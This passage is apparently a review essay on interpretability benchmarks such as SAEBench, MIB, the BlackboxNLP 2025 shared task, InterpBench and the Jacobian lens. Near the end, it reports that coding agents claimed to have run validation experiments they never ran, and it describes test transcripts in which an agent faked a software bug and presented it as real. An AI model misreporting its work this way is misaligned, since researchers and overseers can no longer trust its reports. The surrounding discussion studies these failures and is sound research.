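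*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) gives an example of how this can go wrong, called feature absorption. Suppose an SAE has one feature for pigs and another for mammals. Both should activate whenever a pig is mentioned, but the SAE can activate only the pig feature if that feature also carries the information about mammals. This improves sparsity and keeps reconstruction as good as before, but a researcher who relies on the mammal feature will miss every pig.

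Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight metrics to find out how much such problems matter. The metrics include reconstruction, absorption, whether a language model can describe what a feature responds to, whether a single feature can identify a concept, and whether removing features can erase a model's knowledge of hazardous biology without damaging its other knowledge.

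The rankings often differed between metrics. Among the sparser SAEs, the Matryoshka design, which learns general and specific features at the same time, came fifth of seven on reconstruction, but it did best on five of the eight metrics within the usual range of sparsity. Increasing the number of features from about 4,000 to 65,000 generally improved reconstruction but worsened absorption for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka. On the forgetting task, the closest of the eight to a practical use, the oldest design did about as well as the others despite having the worst reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that gains on the usual measures do not reliably carry over to practical performance.

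This negative result is useful, and researchers could hardly have obtained it while each paper reported mainly reconstruction and sparsity. But most of the other metrics are proxies too. Removing an unwanted association from a small classifier is closer to a practical task than reconstructing activations, but few people need an SAE for it. Karvonen and colleagues also acknowledge that simpler methods beat SAEs on several tasks.

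In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), a SAEBench contributor, tested whether six of its metrics behave as a measure of quality should. He rescored the same SAE with different random seeds, tracked scores during training, and built artificial data whose true features he knew. Two metrics failed badly. Spurious correlation removal measures whether deleting an SAE's features for gender, for example, fixes a classifier that has learned to confuse profession with gender. On the artificial data, this metric ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 imperfect ones. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether deleting the features for one category leaves the others intact. When it deleted 50 or more features, its scores fell as SAEs received more training. Chanin recommends against using either metric.

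Both are among the five metrics on which Matryoshka did best, and Karvonen and colleagues had found that spurious correlation removal was one of the two that separated designs most clearly. The case for Matryoshka is therefore weaker than it looked in 2025. The broader finding about reconstruction has better support, because it also rests on absorption and on the tests of whether single features identify concepts. Chanin did not audit absorption, and the single-feature tests tracked the truth reasonably well on his artificial data.

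Chanin's results are more damaging to the claim about cumulative progress. He trained four slightly different versions of Matryoshka, three times each, and compared their scores. On several metrics a different version won each round, so a single run of the benchmark would mostly measure noise. In Liberman's account, the common task method depends on people recognising small improvements and building on them. Chanin thinks that SAE research needs the same thing and that SAEBench can't yet provide it. The most precise measure in his audit was reconstruction error, which may not matter, so researchers currently have to choose between it and noisier measures of things closer to what they want.

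The noise may be fixable. The most reliable of the metrics he audited for overall quality was a newer version of the concept-identification test, which SAEBench's maintainers added after publication and which uses 113 datasets instead of 5. Even this version had trouble separating similar SAEs, but it distinguished very different ones.

### What the comparisons leave out

A benchmark lets researchers compare methods only on what it measures, and both suites have obvious gaps. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) objects that AxBench's concepts are often very narrow, because they come from SAE features, and that its instructions are sampled at random rather than chosen to test each concept. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) notes that neither AxBench nor MIB tests steering across languages. Karvonen and colleagues say that their metrics miss much of what researchers learn by examining features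 by hand. They also don't combine the eight metrics into one score, because different users care about different things and any weighting would be arbitrary.

The objection is correct, but it applies at least as much to the private tests that came before. A researcher who designs a test for one paper also leaves things out, and readers have less chance of noticing. Chanin needed an agreed set of metrics to show that two of them were bad. Public gaps also encourage others to fill them, as CLaS-Bench did for languages.

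However, each new suite that fills a gap also divides the field's results a little further, and reusing part of an old suite doesn't necessarily prevent this. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) adopts AxBench's three-part score, which runs from 0 to 2, to measure steering towards different levels of thinking, such as "understand" and "evaluate". Its method beats its competitors on five of six levels. But because the task is different, a score of 1.4 there doesn't show how the method would rank against prompting on AxBench's concepts, where prompting scores 1.07.

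## Do rising scores mean better explanations?

In 2025 the BlackboxNLP workshop invited researchers to beat the scores reported in the MIB paper. Several entries did, at least on some tasks. But a higher score is evidence of a better explanation only if the gain exceeds the variation between runs of the same method and comes from something in the model rather than from the method's flexibility.

Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track and one team entered two methods in the variable track, according to the organisers' report, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. Even these small numbers overstate participation, because eight of the nine people on the variable team also belonged to one of the circuit teams, and another circuit team included Dana Arad and Yonatan Belinkov, who helped organise the competition.

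### What the circuit teams changed

The three circuit teams described their work in short papers whose titles all begin *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined existing methods because they suspected that each favours different parts of a model, so an average might be more reliable than any single one. One of their entries averages the scores that three versions of attribution patching give to each connection. They also tried the highest score, the lowest and a weighted average, but the plain average worked best. Another entry starts from attribution patching scores and refines them with edge pruning, a form of mask optimisation. Their hybrid entry averages all four sets of scores.

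Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) kept the scores from attribution patching with integrated gradients but changed how they chose connections from them. A positive score means that a connection helps the model give the right answer, and a negative score means that it works against it. The sign can depend on the examples. On the name task with GPT-2 small, 9.1% of the connections had a positive score in some samples of the training data and a negative score in others. Nikankin and colleagues tried three changes:

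- They filtered out unstable connections, keeping only those whose scores stayed clearly positive or clearly negative over ten resamplings of the data.
- They reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the connections with the highest positive scores, then filled the rest with the largest remaining scores of either sign.
- They replaced MIB's usual way of building a circuit, which starts at the output and works backwards, adding the best available connections at each step. This can miss a better combination, so they used integer programming to choose all the connections at once.

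In the integer programme, each connection e has a score a(e) and a switch x(e), which is 1 if the connection is in the circuit and 0 if not. A solver sets the switches to maximise the sum of a(e) × x(e), using at most k connections. Every component in the circuit must also be connected at both ends, so that information can flow from the input to the output.

Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues score entire paths through the model, from the input words to the final prediction, whereas the other teams score one connection at a time.

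### Small gains over a moving baseline

The table compares these methods to attribution patching with integrated gradients, the strongest of MIB's original methods. Each cell gives CMD, the distance from the full model's behaviour (lower is better), followed by CPR, which rewards circuits for favouring the right answer (higher is better).

| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Colour questions, Qwen-2.5 |
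|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, as first published | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.08 / 1.16 |
| Baseline, private test set | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.73 | 0.05 / 1.15 |
| Mondorf and colleagues, average of three | 0.02 / 2.11 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.07 / 0.79 |
| Mondorf and colleagues, refined scores | 0.03 / 2.37 | 0.02 / 1.71 | 0.07 / 1.16 |
| Mondorf and colleagues, hybrid | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.04 / 1.19 |
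| Nikankin and colleagues | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.71 | 0.08 / 1.04 |
| Brunello and colleagues | 0.02 / 2.24 | 0.57 / 0.35 | – / 0.45 |

The baseline has two rows because the sources disagree about which test set its scores come from. The organisers report the first row as the baseline's scores on the private test set. Mondorf and colleagues attribute those scores to the public test set and report the second row for the private one. If Mondorf and colleagues are right, the organisers compared the entries' scores on the private set with the baseline's scores on the public set.

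The choice of row matters a great deal. Against the private baseline, no entry improved CMD on the name task with either model. The only improvement in CMD was on the colour questions, where the hybrid scored 0.04 and the baseline 0.05 on a private test set of just 50 questions. Averaged over the three columns, the hybrid and the baseline both have a CMD of 0.03. The hybrid's gains in CPR are more convincing, with an average of 1.83 against 1.59. Averaging attribution methods doesn't by itself guarantee a higher CPR, since the average of three methods did much worse than the baseline on the colour questions.

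Brunello and colleagues' method matched the best CMD on GPT-2 small but did badly on Qwen-2.5, where its CMD of 0.57 is not far from the 0.72 that random circuits get. (The organisers list a third CMD for this method, 0.54, under arithmetic, but it probably belongs with the colour questions, where they list the third CPR.) The Qwen-2.5 result is useful because testing only on GPT-2 small, as many interpretability papers have done, would have made the method look like one of the best available.

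No team entered the whole benchmark. Nikankin and colleagues entered nine of the eleven pairings of model and task, and the other two teams entered three each. No team submitted entries for Llama-3.1 on the science questions, or for the fifth model, which contains a known circuit. The organisers allowed partial entries and say that limited memory or computing time may explain the gaps. They did not compare how long the methods take to run.

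Nikankin and colleagues entered nine pairings. Their CMD was better than the published baseline's on three, the same on three and worse on three. Two of the three gains disappear when the comparison is with the private baseline. Their largest loss was on the colour questions with Llama-3.1, where their CMD was 0.45 and the baseline's was 0.14.

Their own tests on the public data show how small the changes were:

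| | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Names, Gemma-2 | Colours, Qwen-2.5 | Colours, Gemma-2 | Easy science, Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMD, baseline | 0.0308 | 0.0374 | 0.0658 | 0.1846 | 0.0880 | 0.0458 |
| CMD, new method | 0.0294 | 0.0370 | 0.0760 | 0.1820 | 0.0907 | 0.0451 |
| CPR, baseline | 2.49 | 2.27 | 5.62 | 1.06 | 1.88 | 1.91 |
| CPR, new method | 2.51 | 2.51 | 5.45 | 1.09 | 1.91 | 1.89 |

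The new method beats the baseline in four of six comparisons on each metric. On CMD, however, its average is slightly worse than the baseline's because the two losses outweigh the four small wins.

The baseline's score also varies. On the colour questions with Qwen-2.5, its CMD is 0.18 in this table, 0.08 in Mueller and colleagues' results and 0.05 on the private test set. Differences in data and settings may explain some of this variation, but it is far larger than the 0.003 by which the new method beats the baseline. The teams' tables give one score per method and pairing, without a margin of error, so readers can't tell which of the smaller gains would appear again in a second run.

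Most of this work is incremental tuning. Nikankin and colleagues chose the share of positive connections separately for each pairing, and Mondorf and colleagues searched for the best training settings for each one. Tuning isn't a fault in itself, but others can build on the improvements only if they are real.

The most informative finding may be that, in early experiments, integer programming did not produce significantly more faithful circuits than the usual procedure, even though it was much better at maximising the total score of the chosen connections. Nikankin and colleagues infer that the scores differ from the connections' true importance. Another possible reason is that, as with exact patching, the connections' combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. In either case, better ways of choosing connections won't help much until researchers have better scores.

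### The winner depends on the metric

The organisers conclude that there is no clear winner. In their results, Nikankin and colleagues have especially strong CMD scores, while Mondorf and colleagues' hybrid has the best CPR.

A choice that improves one metric can worsen the other. On their validation data, Nikankin and colleagues found that filtering out unstable connections improved CPR on all six pairings they tried. But the same filter worsened CMD on the name task with Qwen-2.5, raising it from 0.025 to 0.285. They therefore used the filter only when aiming for CPR. When aiming for CMD, they reserved places for positive connections instead.

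Even a single entry's two scores are measured on different circuits. MIB's code computes CPR using the connections with the highest scores, which leaves out those that work against the right answer, but computes CMD using the connections with the largest absolute scores. The hybrid's CPR of 2.43 and CMD of 0.03 on GPT-2 small therefore come from two sets of circuits built from the same list of connection scores.

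A CPR of 2.43 means the circuits, averaged over all sizes, favour the right name far more strongly than the full model does. The baseline was already well above 1, so a higher CPR here means the circuits move further from the model's behaviour, which doesn't make them a better explanation of it.

Mondorf and colleagues tuned their refined scores to minimise CMD minus CPR. On the name task, the baseline's CMD was already within 0.02 of perfect, whereas CPR is not capped at 1. Almost all of the possible gain therefore came from CPR, which is where their methods improved.

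### Featurizers that bend the space

The variable track had larger gains. Both entries build on DAS, which finds its directions by rotating the model's activation vector. A rotation is linear, so it can't produce features that depend on the activations in a curved or conditional way. One entry passes the features through tanh, a function that squashes large values. The other adds a small neural network as well.

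The table gives the percentage of interventions that had the predicted effect, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The city variables come from RAVEL.

| Variable and model | DAS | With tanh | With a small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| City's continent, Llama-3.1 | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| City's country, Llama-3.1 | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| City's language, Llama-3.1 | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
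| Letter of the answer, Llama-3.1 | 94 (100) | no entry | 95 (100) |
| Position of the answer, Llama-3.1 | 77 (91) | no entry | 81 (94) |
| Letter of the answer, Qwen-2.5 | 86 (95) | 90 (98) | 89 (98) |
| Position of the answer, Qwen-2.5 | 78 (100) | 78 (100) | 81 (100) |
| Carried one, Llama-3.1 | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | no entry |

The gains on RAVEL are substantial, up to 12 points for a city's country. They are smaller on the colour questions, and there is no gain on the carried 1 in the arithmetic task. The team submitted no results for Gemma-2, the name task or the science questions.

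If these scores mean what they appear to mean, Llama-3.1 stores facts about cities in a form that rotations only partly capture. But the organisers warn in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that a powerful non-linear featurizer can potentially locate any feature, including one the model doesn't have. They call for further checks that the learned features are variables the model uses.

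### A map that fits almost any program

The warning draws on a mathematical result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025). The paper studies the kind of test that MIB uses in its variable track. A researcher trains a reversible map from the model's activations to features, then checks whether swapping those features has the effect that a program predicts. If it does, the researcher concludes that the model implements the program. The paper proves that, under its assumptions and without limits on the map, for any such program and network there is some map that makes them fit perfectly, so passing the test doesn't show that the model implements the program.

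For example, suppose the program answers the question "Which continent is Paris in?" by looking up the city's continent and storing it as a variable, but the network does neither.

1. Each input leaves a different pattern of activations in the network, so a powerful enough map can tell from the activations that the prompt was about Paris.
2. Knowing the prompt, the map can work out "Europe" for itself and put it in a feature reserved for the continent. The network need not have computed the continent at that point.
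3. The researcher replaces that feature with the value from a prompt about Tokyo. The features now describe a prompt about Paris with the continent set to Asia.
4. The map has to turn this combination back into activations. Somewhere in the space of possible activations is a pattern that makes the rest of the network answer "Asia", and the map can choose it.

The network passes the test because of the map, which behaves like a huge lookup table with one entry for each input and another for each possible swap.

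The proof needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so the map can always identify the input.
- In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough room to hold the program's variables in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers to the task when nobody intervenes.

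Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable for real language models. They prove that the assumption about distinct activations almost certainly holds for transformers before training, if one ignores numerical rounding. They acknowledge that the assumption about outputs can fail in theory, because a language model's final layer may be too narrow to produce every possible output, but they cite evidence that this rarely matters in practice.

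The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it by training on a limited set of examples. So Sutter and colleagues also trained maps of increasing power. In one experiment, a small network received two pairs of vectors and had to say whether it was true that either both pairs matched or neither did. The researchers tested a program that checks each pair separately and then compares the results. With a linear map, the program fitted the early layers well but the third layer much less well, which might suggest that the third layer no longer keeps the two results separate. With a non-linear map, the program fitted every layer almost perfectly. The most powerful maps even achieved over 80% accuracy on networks with random weights.

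They then ran the name task on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Their program chooses its answer by checking whether the names occur in the order "A and B … A gave to" or "A and B … B gave to". The two smallest models never learned the task, yet non-linear maps made the program fit models of every size, and the fit was perfect when the models had random weights. A model that has learned nothing can't be following the program, so the map must have supplied the method.

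In practice, the maps have limits. For the small network, Sutter and colleagues also tested a program that copies the first vector and then computes the answer. None of their maps scored above about 50% on it, probably because the maps were too small. And when the name task's training and test sets shared no names, the non-linear map failed on the new names because it had learned something about particular names instead of a general rule.

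### An old problem with probes

Interpretability researchers have faced this difficulty before with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a variable, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. If a simple probe succeeds, the activations probably contain the variable in a usable form, but a powerful probe might succeed by computing the variable itself from other information the activations contain about the input.

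Researchers hoped that interventions would identify variables the model uses and exclude those the probe had computed. A probe only reads activations, while DAS changes them and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. Sutter and colleagues show that the same problem returns with a powerful map, because the map also determines which activations the researcher puts into the model.

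Keeping to linear maps reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. Sutter and colleagues cite earlier studies in which methods of this kind scored above chance on random models. In their own experiments, a linear map sometimes got more answers right than the network itself, which suggests that the map too had partly learned the task. Some variables may also have a non-linear form, which a linear test would miss. Sutter and colleagues call this choice between an uninformative test and one that misses real variables the non-linear representation dilemma.

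The BlackboxNLP featurizers may not have this problem. They are much simpler than the eight-layer maps that fitted random models, and the organisers say the more powerful one uses its small network only during training. That method also did no better than the plain tanh version on RAVEL, although extra capacity should have helped if the featurizers were doing the computation themselves. And the tanh version didn't improve on DAS for the carry-the-one variable, so it can't impose any variable a researcher likes. These are reasons to take the gains seriously, but they are indirect, and direct tests would take fairly little effort.

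One control is to train the same featurizer on a copy of Llama-3.1 with random weights. A high score there would show that the featurizer can produce the effect without relying on anything the model learned. To allow this control, MIB would have to change its rule of discarding every example the model gets wrong, because a random model gets nearly everything wrong.

Researchers could also adapt an earlier control for probes. They could assign each city to a continent at random, then train the featurizer so that a swap makes the model answer according to these assignments. The model has never seen the assignments, so any success would measure how much the featurizer can memorise. The gap between the scores on the real and random assignments would be better evidence than the real score alone.

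Testing featurizers on cities they weren't trained on would also help. The organisers list a public and a private test set for every other task but only one test set for RAVEL, where the featurizers gained most. A featurizer that failed on new cities would have memorised examples, as Sutter and colleagues' map did with names. Success would be encouraging but not decisive, because a powerful map could learn a general rule that the model doesn't use.

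Researchers could also report how the score changes with the power of the map. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, an eight-layer map fitted the program at every stage of training, even before the model could do the task. Simpler maps fitted only later, and a linear map's success roughly followed the model's success at the task. This suggests that training made the relevant information easier to find. Sutter and colleagues say that such results incline them to favour linear maps but that they can't justify this formally, and nobody has a principled rule for how powerful a map should be.

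### Can a benchmark kill bad ideas?

The trouble with the featurizers supports Furman's view that interpretability lacks a benchmark that quietly eliminates bad ideas, as ImageNet does for mainstream machine learning. Without one, he argues, researchers have repeatedly become excited about methods that later disappointed them. His examples are saliency maps (images that highlight the parts of an input a model supposedly relied on), the study of individual neurons, and SAEs, though he thinks SAEs may still have some promise. Each time, follow-up work showed that the early insight was mostly noise, easy to fake, or true only in hand-picked cases.

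Furman also cites a study that applied standard neuroscience methods to the 6502, a simple microprocessor that engineers understand completely. One method was to remove parts of the chip and see what failed, much as interpretability researchers do with networks. The methods produced plausible accounts that missed how the processor worked.

One of InterpBench's creators replied that the microprocessor study also suggests a solution. If tools can fail on a system that people fully understand, researchers should test them on such systems first. They could then concentrate on making the test models realistic enough, rather than guarding against every possible source of error.

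InterpBench is an attempt to build such models. Gupta and colleagues start with a known program, usually one compiled into a transformer by Tracr. They decide in advance which components of a second transformer should carry out each step of the program, then train it to do so. During training, they swap the value of a variable in the program, make the corresponding swap in the matching component of the second transformer, and penalise that transformer if the two outputs differ.

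Even if the chosen components respond correctly to swaps, other components may also affect the answer unnoticed. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swapped components that should play no part, and penalised the model if its answer changed. They trained the models until they passed both tests on every validation example. Without the extra penalty, they found that components outside the planned circuit did affect the output.

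The resulting models have weights much more like those of ordinary trained networks than Tracr's models do, since most of the weights in Tracr's models are zero. Researchers also know the correct circuit in each one, which they don't for ordinary networks. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of these models to test how well five search methods distinguish the connections in the planted circuit from the rest.

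In these results, Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), which uses interventions to decide which connections belong in a circuit, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the model's components. Earlier comparisons, which relied largely on circuits that people had found by hand, had shown little difference between the two. ACDC was statistically indistinguishable from attribution patching with integrated gradients, and plain attribution patching did badly.

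On MIB, by contrast, plain attribution patching has an average CMD almost as good as that of the version with integrated gradients. InterpBench has the advantage of known circuits, but its models may put plain attribution patching at a disadvantage. The method relies on gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the activations, and Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients in their models were unusually small. They suggest that training the models to pass every test may have caused this. If so, the method's low score on InterpBench may reflect how people planted the circuits more than how well it would find natural ones.

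Even the planted circuits are open to some doubt. They held up when Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with average values, but when zeros were used instead, components outside the circuit also affected the answer. Gupta and colleagues accept that the circuits may not be entirely true, though they note that many researchers consider replacement with zeros unreliable. As with Miller and colleagues' Tracr example, knowing the program didn't completely settle which parts of the network carry it out.

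The models are also very small, and each performs only one task. Gupta and colleagues did not test SAEs on them, because models this simple have too few features for the results to be informative. They see InterpBench as a minimum requirement because they think a method that can't find the right circuit here won't give faithful results on a large language model. That claim may not hold, since the small gradients could cause a method to fail on these models but not on others.

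Furman agreed that models with known circuits are a valuable research direction. But he replied that nobody can trust such a benchmark enough to stop taking ordinary scientific care, or to pursue a higher InterpBench score the way people pursue higher scores on a test of general knowledge. The evidence so far supports him. InterpBench exposed a difference that earlier tests had missed, so it can help eliminate weak methods, but somebody still has to find out why a method scored badly.

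### Rewarding the checks

A competition can reward this kind of care as well as high scores. For its October 2026 workshop, BlackboxNLP added a special track on the reproducibility and reliability of interpretability research. Its Reproducibility Challenge asks participants to test published findings against random and trivial baselines, and to check whether the findings hold for other datasets, languages and experimental settings. The gains on RAVEL would be a good candidate for these tests.

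Such checks matter more as AI agents begin to do interpretability research themselves. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about his work with Xiaoyan Bai and Ari Holtzman, Chenhao Tan says that coding agents can already search for circuits when asked. He thinks the main difficulty is deciding whether to trust the results. On a problem like the name task, one agent claimed to validate a circuit but ran no experiment and only checked whether a component was on a list it had been given. Other agents claimed to have removed components and measured the effect, but their code contained no such test.

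MIB would catch some of these failures, because the organisers run the interventions themselves and ignore what entrants claim to have done. It offers less protection against an agent that tries thousands of settings on the public data and submits the best result. The weekly limit on submissions doesn't stop an agent from finding a featurizer that learns the task for the model.

Tan and his colleagues are building another agent to review the first. It checks whether the code follows the research plan, whether the results can be reproduced, and whether the finding helps predict what happens in a new situation. The last check comes closest to testing whether an explanation is good, and Tan describes it as the hardest, partly because human reviewers disagree about what it means for a finding to generalise. He adds that nobody yet knows how to evaluate the reviewing agent.

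## Do fixed test suites crowd out exploratory work?

Even a benchmark with reliable scores could harm interpretability if it drew researchers away from work that no benchmark can score. The argument that this will happen has four steps:

1. Researchers have not settled what the basic units of a network are, or which questions to ask about them.
2. Anyone who builds a fixed test suite has to assume some answers.
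3. Reviewers and employers reward high scores, so researchers pursue them.
4. Work that might have changed the units or the questions goes undone.

The evidence gets thinner further down the list.

### An unsettled field

Most people in the field would agree that its basics are unsettled. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) synthesises the views of more than two dozen researchers, including Lindsey, Nanda, Casper and Atticus Geiger, who helped build MIB. In it, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues write that neurons and attention heads make poor units of analysis because a single one often responds to several unrelated things, and that some representations may span multiple layers. They consider SAE features an imperfect replacement.

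Test suites assume answers to some research questions. In MIB's circuit track, a circuit has to consist of the model's components and connections, and the organisers choose the task. Sharkey and colleagues doubt that choosing a task first is a good way to reverse-engineer a model. They cite Miller and colleagues' finding that a circuit can match a model's average behaviour on a task but match its behaviour on individual examples poorly. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that researchers might do better to study the model to find out how its work divides into tasks.

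A small transformer learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. A person might add the numbers by carrying, but the network used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. A test suite built around carrying would have given no credit for this discovery. MIB tests whether methods can find the carried one, so it could have the same flaw. But MIB's variable track accepts any featurizer, and SAEBench compares different ways of dividing up activations, so both leave partly open the question of which units to analyze.

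There is much less evidence that careers and reviews depend on scores. Olah and Jermyn, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, give a reason why this might be true: standard plots need a single number, and other scientists readily accept results in a familiar format. But they write from experience at Anthropic and give no data on hiring or peer review. Orgad and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers face too little pressure to show gains on benchmarks. Only a handful of teams entered MIB's competition, which also suggests that few researchers feel they need a place on its leaderboard.

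However, researchers can optimize for a metric even without a leaderboard. Nanda's team spent much of 2024 working on SAEs and measured progress by reconstruction and sparsity. They now think they would have progressed much faster with a different measure.

### Looking before measuring

Olah and Jermyn argue that interpretability is too young to rely on summary statistics. Their example is Anscombe's quartet, four datasets that share a mean, standard deviation and correlation but look completely different when plotted. In a mature field, researchers know what such numbers leave out. In interpretability, they say, some papers define a metric and measure it with great care without establishing that it tracks the property they claim it does.

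They include their own work in this criticism. Their team tried a new penalty for training SAEs, and the summary statistics looked promising. They realised the statistics were misleading only when they later examined the features.

They also argue that a metric can help decide between a few known hypotheses but is little help in finding new ones. A physicist in the 1800s could have compared every available theory of why the Sun shines and still missed the right one, because nobody yet knew about nuclear physics.

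Without a metric, researchers need some other reason to trust what they see. Olah and Jermyn propose looking for a "signal of structure", meaning a pattern that is too detailed to be noise and can't have come from the instrument or any source other than the thing being studied. Robert Hooke needed no error bars when he saw cells through a microscope, and the finding would have stood even if he had looked at hundreds of dull specimens first.

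Ruling out other sources of apparent structure is the hard part of qualitative work. Some saliency maps, for example, look richly structured mainly because they reproduce the structure of the input image. Olah and Jermyn accept that researchers can easily fool themselves with qualitative work. They would keep metrics, but they want researchers to develop them from observation and treat new ones with suspicion.

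### Curve detectors

One of their examples comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier with neurons that respond to curved edges. Researchers found a pattern in the weights between these neurons. Olah and Jermyn consider the pattern far too complex to be noise, but they accept that people could disagree about what it means.

Observation alone could not settle that disagreement. Sharkey and colleagues recount that Cammarata and colleagues tested their interpretation in 2020 by replacing parts of a curve detector with simple parts they had built by hand. This test is demanding because someone who misunderstands how a part works is unlikely to be able to build a substitute for it.

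It is hard to see how a leaderboard could have rewarded the original discovery of curve detectors. MIB covers only language models, but the larger obstacle is that its organisers must name a task before anyone can search for the circuit. Nobody could have set the task of finding curve detectors without already suspecting that they existed. Once Cammarata and colleagues had an explanation, other researchers could score handmade replacements by how closely they reproduced the original neuron's responses.

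### The J-space

Lindsey's team works in a similar way on current models, exploring first and using an objective task mainly as a final check. To answer a question such as "What is the Assistant persona?", they might try features, probes, steering and prefills (writing the beginning of the model's answer for it). What they learn often then helps with an objective task.

A recent project that Lindsey supervised shows how this can work. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) wanted to know which of a model's internal representations it could put into words. They drew on global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness in which information becomes available for speech and reasoning when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once.

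Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. For each layer ℓ, they compute a matrix:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the activation vector at layer ℓ and position t in the text, and t′ is the same position or a later one. The fraction measures how a tiny change in that vector affects the vector near the end of the model. Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and 1,000 prompts so that the result reflects what the model is generally ready to output, not just its output in one context. To read an activation, they multiply it by J(ℓ), then apply the model's final step for turning vectors into word scores, which produces a ranked list of words.

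For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears on this list in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains it. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that also required an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

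Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the activations they can build from a few of these word directions. They chose the directions only for their connection to speech, and were surprised that the model also uses them to reason. To check that this wasn't an artefact of the lens, they built representations of the intermediate concepts by another method and split each one into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part contained only about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, and on 6% when they prevented the J-space from changing in response.

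The model doesn't use the J-space for everything. When given a Spanish passage and asked for a famous author in that language, it named García Márquez. After the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, it named Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked.

The researchers tested the finding by using it to design a training method. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, teaching it what to say when someone interrupts and asks it to reflect should also affect its behaviour when nobody interrupts. They trained Haiku 4.5 on ethical reflections of this kind, then tested it on transcripts in which an agent had faked a software bug and had to report its progress. On a scale where 0 is admitting the fake and 1 is presenting it as real, the average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When they removed the directions for ethics-related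 words, the average rose back to 0.22.

The evidence has gaps. In a test that applied the same swap to many different questions, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded at normal strength, and swaps of number words did poorly. The lens can only identify concepts that fit into a single vocabulary item, and Gurnee and colleagues can't interpret some of its output.

Outside experts also examined the work before publication. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that they exchanged several rounds of comments with Lindsey while the report was still changing, partly in response to their questions. They are well placed to judge the comparison with the brain because they helped develop the theory behind it. Anthropic chose its commentators, as its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows, but the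 researchers also released their code and prompts for anyone to use. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an article explaining the method, aims to reproduce a small example on an open model.

### How the J-lens would have ranked

An obvious way to rank such lenses is by how well their readings match the model's next word. The tuned lens, an earlier tool, learns a correction for each layer to improve this match. The logit lens, older still, applies the model's final step directly to the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens did best by this measure and the J-lens did worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the network.

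They consider this a strength of the J-lens, because a lens that shows the answer early can hide the steps that lead to it. On one prompt, the J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The tuned lens shows "red" from a little over a third of the way through the model onward.

Gurnee and colleagues also built six sets of prompts whose intermediate concepts they knew in advance, and the J-lens came first on all six. But they designed these tests around what their lens is meant to do, the practice that supporters of shared benchmarks object to. The intervention results are better evidence because they measure an effect on the model's answers. In all three models, swaps with J-lens directions redirected the answer substantially more often than swaps with the other two lenses.

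The discovery would probably not have scored well on the existing interpretability suites either. The J-lens doesn't produce a circuit, so it couldn't be entered in MIB's circuit track. It could perhaps be entered in the variable track, where one of the variables is a city's continent, since "Asia" and "Europe" are ordinary words. But its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model's layers, and MIB averages over layers, which would lower its score. It would do very badly on a reconstruction test like SAEBench's, because the J-space accounts for at most about a tenth of the variance in the model's activations. None of these scores would reflect the main finding, that the representations a model can report are also the ones it uses for flexible reasoning.

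Gurnee and colleagues used fixed tests of model capabilities to explore what the J-space does. They suppressed it and ran the model on fourteen tasks, several of them standard benchmarks. Scores barely changed on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification but fell sharply on multi-step reasoning, translation and summarising. Researchers can use benchmarks in this way to study a mechanism without trying to top the rankings.

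### Has exploration suffered?

The two discoveries show that useful work can fall outside a leaderboard, but they don't show that leaderboards prevent it. Gurnee and colleagues published theirs more than a year after MIB appeared, but this is only weak evidence against crowding out, because Anthropic employs its researchers to do such work and published the paper on its own site. If scores influence careers, the effect should be strongest on students and academics who need conference reviewers to accept their papers.

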